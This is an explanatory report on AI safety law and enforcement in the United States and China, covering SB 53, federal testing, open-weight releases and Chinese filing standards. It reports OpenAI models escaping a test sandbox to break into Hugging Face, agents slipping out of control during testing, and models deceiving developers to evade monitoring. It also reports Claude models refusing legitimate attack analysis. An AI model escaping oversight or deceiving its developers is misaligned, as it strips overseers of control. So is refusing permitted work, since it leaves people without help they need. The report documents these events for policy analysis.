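# AI safety measures in the United States and elsewhere: rules, enforcement and open-weight models

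## Safety measures, enforcement and the developers compared

AI safety measures are the steps developers and governments take to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A person may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, or a model may act in ways nobody asked for. Most of the measures concern general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code. These models can also carry out tasks by themselves, as agents, once other software connects them to files and websites.

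OpenAI brought such models to wide public attention with ChatGPT in November 2022. A little over two years later, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its model R1, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that develop powerful models and offer them for download. Comparing the safety of different countries' AI therefore means comparing products that are developed under different legal systems and reach their users by different routes.

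### Kinds of safety measure

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of defence-in-depth, in which developers add safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring so that if one fails, the others still work.

Some safeguards are trained into the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on how to respond, which can teach it to refuse harmful requests. Huawei and Zhejiang University did this in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Safe, their version of R1. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports a block rate of nearly 100% against 14 common threats, but only a little over 40% against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. The model also refuses "politically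 sensitive content", so developers who say they have trained a model to be safe can mean rather different things.

System-level safeguards operate outside the model. Filters block requests and answers on forbidden subjects, and accounts let the company see who is asking and ban users. The company can also limit access to the whole model. In 2026, Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). For agents, safeguards also cover the permissions they receive and the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which they run, according to Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, quoted in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

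Developers use tests for dangerous capabilities to judge how much protection a model needs, but testing alone does not prevent harm. In 2025 three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody create a biological weapon. Adding safeguards at that point was more cautious than waiting for proof, which the tests had not provided.

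A developer can also limit who gets the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy. DeepSeek published a policy of this kind in December 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out its three levels:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest model already available for download. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights.
- L2: the model matches or beats that strongest downloadable model but falls short of the global frontier. DeepSeek must first analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval. Before it publishes the weights it must also test the model without guardrails, and consider a release in stages.
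- L3: the model matches or beats the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek assigns the level separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model that trails the leaders overall can therefore still be placed in L3 for cyberattacks. The policy is weaker because DeepSeek judges its own margin of safety and because the line between L1 and L2 moves. Each time any developer publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek may release more under the lightest conditions.

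### Open and closed weights

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical dials, and most of what the model has learned ends up in those numbers. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the numbers on private servers, and people send questions through an app or an API (a connection for other programs) without getting a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the numbers for anyone to download, run and modify.

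Open-weight models are often loosely called "open source". Meinhardt and colleagues note that many people reserve that term for developers who also share training data and code, which few do. Licences also vary. Alibaba released Qwen3 under a standard licence that allows almost any use, while Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, required companies that used its Kimi K2 on a large scale (more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue) to credit the model.

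Safety depends on who controls the model after release. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, change the filters when a new danger appears, or switch the model off. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that filters on the developer's own service do not necessarily carry over to a copy that runs elsewhere. For that reason, DeepSeek's approval of a model for its website does not automatically allow publication of the weights. A copy does keep the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but its new owner can train them away.

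The developer also cannot take the weights back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulated widely after it was withdrawn. Developers have to test an open-weight model before release, because afterwards they can do little with the results.

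Leaving a dangerous ability out of a model is one protection that is more likely to still work after someone downloads the model. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

Many people use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's open-weight models through those companies' own apps, where the developer has as much control over the service and the user's data as the owner of a closed model would. Open-weight models differ from closed ones because people can also run a private copy outside the developer's control.

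Closed models also have weaknesses. Their weights can be stolen, so the *Safety Security Framework* (2025), one developer's safety plan, provides for encrypting unreleased weights and defending against insiders. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, while open weights let many researchers examine a model. RedMonk sees commercial motives on both sides. Anthropic, which warns of the dangers of open weights, competes with open-weight models, and Nvidia sells more hardware when those models spread.

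Critics of closed models gained a good example in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face's staff first asked two Claude models to help analyse the attack, but both refused much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish between taking an exploit apart and launching one. The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. No vendor could withhold that model's help from the staff, but an attacker with the same file would have had it too.

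### Four stages of enforcement

Companies may adopt such safeguards voluntarily or because the law requires them, and a legal duty may exist for years before anyone is held accountable for breaking it. Enforcement has four stages. At stage one, the rule is in force and binds developers. At stage two, an authority has the power to enforce it, for instance by demanding documents or imposing fines. At stage three, the authority opens a formal inquiry into a particular company, and at stage four it issues an order or a penalty.

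A law's stage on this scale has little to do with how strict it is. The European Union's AI Act sets demanding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them started only on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the Act's rules for these models sat at stage one for a year. Italy's data-protection authority works with a narrower law, which covers personal data but not hacking tools or biological weapons. Yet TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a guide for corporate buyers, records that the authority had already ordered a block on DeepSeek's app, which is stage four. The authority could act sooner because its law and powers were already established.

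The Italian order applied to the app, not to the copies of DeepSeek's weights that people run on their own machines. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that restricted the app on official devices. These restrictions limit what civil servants may install but impose no duty on the developer, so they are not penalties in the sense used here.

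### The main developers

The table lists the best-known developers by home country, with examples of what each has released and kept closed. It is not complete, and new releases can change the entries.

| Home country | Developer | Open-weight examples | Closed-weight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-2, gpt-oss | GPT-3, GPT-5.6 |
| United States | Anthropic | none | Claude, Mythos |
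| United States | Google | Gemma | Gemini |
| United States | Meta | Llama | Muse Spark |
| United States | xAI | early Grok | later Grok |
| United States | Nvidia, IBM, Thinking Machines | Nemotron, Granite, Inkling | |
| China | DeepSeek | V3, R1 | |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-4.5, GLM-5.2 | GLM-5-Turbo |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | |
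| China | Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | earlier Ernie |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Medium 3 |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, Naver, Upstage | EXAONE, HyperCLOVA X SEED, Solar | larger HyperCLOVA X |
| Canada | Cohere | Command (non-commercial licence) | |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon | |

Both China and the United States produce open-weight and closed models, though press coverage often reduces this to an open China against a closed America, as in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The best-performing American models are closed, and *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI as a security threat, identifies at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. But Nvidia, IBM, Google and OpenAI all publish weights. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* lists closed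 models from Alibaba and Z.ai, along with the video generators of ByteDance and Kuaishou, and attributes the shift to closed models to the need for revenue.

Companies also switch between open and closed releases, so openness is best treated as a property of a single model version. Baidu's chief executive prominently defended closed models until the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reports that Meta went the other way in April 2026 with Muse Spark, its first fully closed model. According to Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026), Alibaba began to withhold its strongest models in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max but kept publishing smaller ones. By September 2026 it had opened part of its Qwen 3.8-Max line. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, warned against taking Alibaba's turn toward closed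 models as typical of China.

Differences in filtering complicate comparisons between countries. If a researcher tests Claude, through Anthropic's service, against a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, any difference might come from the two countries' rules, the two companies' practices, or the filters that surround Claude but not the downloaded model. A test of Kimi against an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would be fairer but still imperfect, since RedMonk observes that Chinese open-weight models tend to be much larger than American ones.

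### Four gaps that people confuse

A claim that "the gap" between American and foreign AI is closing may be about written rules, enforcement, safeguards or capability, and each needs different evidence.

The gap in written rules between two countries narrows when a duty that binds developers in one, such as testing models before release, comes into force in the other. The legal text shows whether this has happened, and its scope matters as much as its severity. Chinese regulation has so far dealt mostly with public online services inside China, according to Actualno, so a strict Chinese rule and a strict European one may not cover the same release. A voluntary policy like DeepSeek's does not narrow the gap, but it could if a legislature made it compulsory. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* mentions a small number of jurisdictions where risk-management practices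 are starting to become legal requirements.

Movement through the four stages, including new powers, inquiries into named developers and orders that a company had to obey, is a better measure of enforcement than the number of fines. Fines are a poor measure because a year without any may mean that developers complied or that nobody checked.

Safeguards should be judged by testing how models behave. The gap narrows if models from both countries, tested under the same conditions, refuse the same harmful requests about equally often and resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking equally well. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Testers should report results with system-level filters on and off, because only the results with filters off show what a downloaded copy would do. A growing number of published safety policies is weaker evidence, because policies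 show only what companies intend.

Capability is the easiest of the four to quantify, but also the easiest to misread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measures the lag between models in months and in points on an index that combines many tests. It compares open models with closed ones, so readers who take it as a comparison of China and the United States make the mistake described above. Results can also depend on who runs the tests. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the US government's testing centre, CAISI, which found that many leading models performed differently in independent checks than in their developers' own reports.

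The four can move in different directions, and a change in one can alter how much another matters. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation, but judged that it was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. A more capable successor with the same omission would be more worrying, even though the gap in safeguards would be the same.

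## United States: published safety plans and voluntary testing

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish the kind of safety documentation that DeepSeek V3.2 lacked. Congress has passed no comparable law. The federal government tests models only if their developers agree, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating how companies build AI.

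California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In 2024, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts, the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, also covers only the largest models but requires less of their developers.

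### Whom SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers and have most of the duties.

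These definitions do not depend on where a company is based. A Chinese developer that passed the compute threshold and offered its model in California would seem to meet them, although the state would still have to bring the company before its courts to enforce the law. Open-weight releases also count, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify.

Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. The legislature conceded in the statute that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered, which is difficult when only the developer knows how much computing power it used.

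### What developers must publish

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
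- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice therefore falls outside the definition, however serious the result.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one and follow it; review it every year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
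| Report with each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a means of contact | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Risks from using models inside the company | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

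The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but once it has published its framework, failing to follow it violates the law even if nobody is harmed.

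A system card can serve as the report on a new model if it contains the required information. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

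### Which incidents they must report

Frontier developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
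- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries. KQED concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation it was running. The lack of injuries is the better reason, because the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of event and only to tests meant to provoke deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. If the models also deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring, the company might have had to report that, depending on how much the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe.

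Legislators left this gap deliberately. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they narrowed several kinds of incident during negotiations over the bill to those that actually result in harm. The public will also see little of what companies do report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Early in the law's first year, the office had only an interim contact for reports and had not yet released its official system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

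### Who can sue, and for how much

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

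Members of the public cannot sue over a missing or misleading report. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it. These protections matter because only employees can see much of what the law covers, such as the testing of unreleased models.

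### What New York, Illinois and California's audit bills add

MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, described New York's RAISE Act as similar to the final version of California's SB 53 while the bill awaited the governor's signature. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53 sets. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer that operates in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

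Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits of whether developers complied with their own safety plans, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final version of SB 53 instead requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

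Two other California bills focus on the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would give people a way to report misconduct by them. Neither bill would require developers to undergo an audit, though SB 813's legal protection would give them an incentive to seek certification. A lenient certifying body could shield a careless developer from lawsuits by people it harmed, so the quality of these bodies would be very important.

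### Federal testing and the White House accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. The center's tasks include assessing the capabilities of American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security flaws or foreign influence that might come with adversaries' models.

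CAISI can test a downloadable Chinese model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American one. It works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that CAISI began making further agreements in 2026 for unclassified tests of national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These agreements can give a company useful warnings before release, but they are not a licence.

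CAISI's two roles are also a reason to read its work with some care. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Commerce Department oversees the tests and has an interest in their outcome, though that does not make them wrong.

In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to accept agreements with CAISI as part of one way to comply with its rules. SB 53 only allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules, if that standard is at least roughly as strict. A voluntary testing agreement with no duty to report incidents would not seem to qualify.

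In May 2026 the administration was considering a much stronger system, in which some frontier models would need government clearance before release. National Law Review notes that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new medicines. The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September was milder. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. On paper, the promise of outside auditors goes beyond SB 53, but breaking it is not illegal, unlike dropping a published safety framework in California.

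A day later, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress has set no safety standard for frontier models, but the FTC can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could act on a misleading safety claim.

### Attempts to override state laws

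As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the other state laws. Attempts to pass one go back to the summer of 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Butler (2025) writes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that 99 senators voted it down. Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against federal override.

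Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to go further. Under its plan, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

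An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make one harder to defend. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as objecting that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws such as Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

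The main proposal in Congress has become less restrictive for states. It began in June 2026 as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million. The later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws described above.

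Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. Under that version, SB 53 would remain in force wherever it protected people better than the federal law, although someone would have to decide what counts as better protection.

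A bill looks unlikely to pass quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was not confident that a comprehensive one could pass in that time. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, expected some progress but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

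### What authorities have done so far

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation in February, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws (Fortune, 2026).

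In September, the Midas Project made another, more specific complaint. OpenAI had published a framework in May in which it promised to assign each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The group could find no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had assessed the models under a different internal framework and had complied with the law. The dispute is a good test of the duty to follow a published plan because outsiders can compare the plan with the system cards, but only the attorney general can take it to court.

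The Hugging Face attack drew a stronger response. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama opened an investigation in August (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California also began a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

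On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about safety and tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Both rest on general law rather than SB 53's own penalty clause. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, so 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for one breach of SB 53. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

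An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

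Authorities have also used general law against other harms. In January 2026 Bonta's office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images produced by its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and other users when California filed its case. Such suits can change how a company treats its users, but they do not address the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53.

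### Whether disclosure and liability are enough

Anthropic backed SB 53 partly because it relies on disclosure and does not prescribe technical requirements, an approach the company summed up as "trust but verify", according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The argument has some force, because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, and a legislature that fixed them in law could soon be enforcing outdated ones. Disclosure also turns voluntary promises into duties. In California, a company now risks a lawsuit if it ignores its own safety plan, which it could do quietly before 2026.

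Supporters can add that general liability covers gaps in the disclosure rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report most such cases unless someone was hurt, yet the state obtained the figure and is using it in court. If Bonta wins, other developers will have a financial reason to test more carefully, even where no rule specifies how.

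Critics object that the developer still decides whether to release a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments before deployment, but it sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold the model back, and no official has to approve the decision. A company can also weaken its own framework, provided it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. According to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law amounts to companies adopting a voluntary plan of their choice and being honest about it.

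Liability does not fill this gap very well, because fines and court orders usually come after the harm and a company could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. Audits would help show whether developers keep their promises, but an auditor who checks a company against its own plan can do little about a weak plan. Schruers wants lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before they require one. Fiefia sees a conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.

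The critics have the stronger argument about release, since neither SB 53 nor a voluntary agreement with CAISI gives anyone outside the company the power to block it. California's government seems to regard the present law as incomplete. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November it recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state. None of these proposals binds developers yet.

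### The stage of enforcement reached

At the end of 2024, the United States had not reached stage one for frontier model safety, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Congress had passed no law on it. It was still one day short at the end of 2025, because SB 53 became law in September but took effect on 1 January 2026.

In December 2026, SB 53 is at stage two. Its duties apply and the attorney general can seek penalties, but no formal inquiry under the law has become public. Enforcement under general law has reached stage three through the FTC's inquiry and the state investigations of OpenAI, and California's lawsuit could take it to stage four if a court issues an order or a penalty. New York's RAISE Act will join SB 53 at stage two on 1 January 2027.

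## China: government filing before public release

Chinese regulators can keep an AI service from the public until they have accepted its safety assessment, a power that no authority in the United States has. Companies go through this procedure, known as filing, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state internet regulator. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other government bodies, provide the legal basis for filing and took effect on 15 August 2023.

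The measures set no threshold for training compute or revenue. They cover a small company's chatbot if the public in mainland China can use it, but not a far more powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally.

### Who must file

In a guide for foreign companies, *外资企业大模型落地中国*, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) divides the decision into four questions:

1. Does the product generate text, images, audio or video? A model that only sorts or ranks search results in the background does not count, but adding a chat or translation function to old software can bring it under the measures.
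2. Does the company offer the product to the public in mainland China?
3. Who provides the service? The provider can be the model's developer, a company that sells access through an API, or one that builds the model into its own app.
4. Which procedure applies, filing or registration?

Filing applies to companies that provide their own generative model. An app that calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler procedure, called registration, with the local cyberspace office. The app must show users the model's name and filing number, and its operator is still responsible for what the app produces.

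Foreign companies have used both routes. Siemens filed its own model, Xiaoyu, in December 2025, and Mercedes-Benz built its in-car assistant on a ByteDance model. In each case, a legal entity in China took responsibility for the service.

Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm under separate rules. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that whether a service falls into this category depends on who can use it and whether its output can spread. A chatbot open to everyone, with a button for sharing answers, probably qualifies, while an office tool for employees usually does not. The provider normally has to submit the assessment report before launch. It applies through its provincial cyberspace office, which examines the documents and passes them to the national regulator, the CAC. The CAC had counted 302 filed services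 by the end of 2024.

### How a model passes or fails

Providers test their models against GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that has applied since 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), calls for providers to build three banks of test questions and update each at least once a month. One bank is used to check whether the model's answers are acceptable, another contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains sensitive but legitimate questions it should answer.

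The table gives the standard's minimum figures and applies them to two invented models.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | 960 (96%) |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 920 (92%) | 950 (95%) |
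| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | 297 (99%) |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% | 12 (4%) | 24 (8%) |
| Result | | | | Pass | Fail |

Model B gives more acceptable answers than Model A and refuses more of the forbidden questions. It fails because it also refuses 24 of the 300 legitimate questions, and the limit is 15. The legitimate questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every question related to politics.

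The 90% test applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a model that passes has some protection trained into it. The standard also requires system-level safeguards. Providers must screen what users type, suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, and employ enough staff to monitor the service. They must also check training data before and after collecting it, and drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

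Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a consultancy's overview, lists the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". A provider would still take a risk by ignoring them, because the standard was written to support filing.

Providers also write their own test questions, so a careless provider could choose easy ones. Several companies that must pass the test, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft the standard. The Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard into English doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given the fast pace of competition and new releases among Chinese companies.

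### What the assessment leaves out

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography.
- Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex or age.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets.
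- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, and each of the other risks needs at least 20. The questions that a model should refuse need to cover only those 17 risks.

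None of the 31 is about a model's dangerous capabilities. A question about making a bomb could fall under terrorism or harm to health, and a refusal would count in the model's favor. But the standard does not test how much a model could help a trained biologist make a pathogen, whether it can break into a computer network by itself, or whether it would try to escape its developer's control. A refusal rate cannot measure these things, because a model can refuse a plainly worded request and still comply when jailbroken.

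The standard covers some technical security. Providers must look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and monitor their services for attacks such as malicious instructions in the input. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

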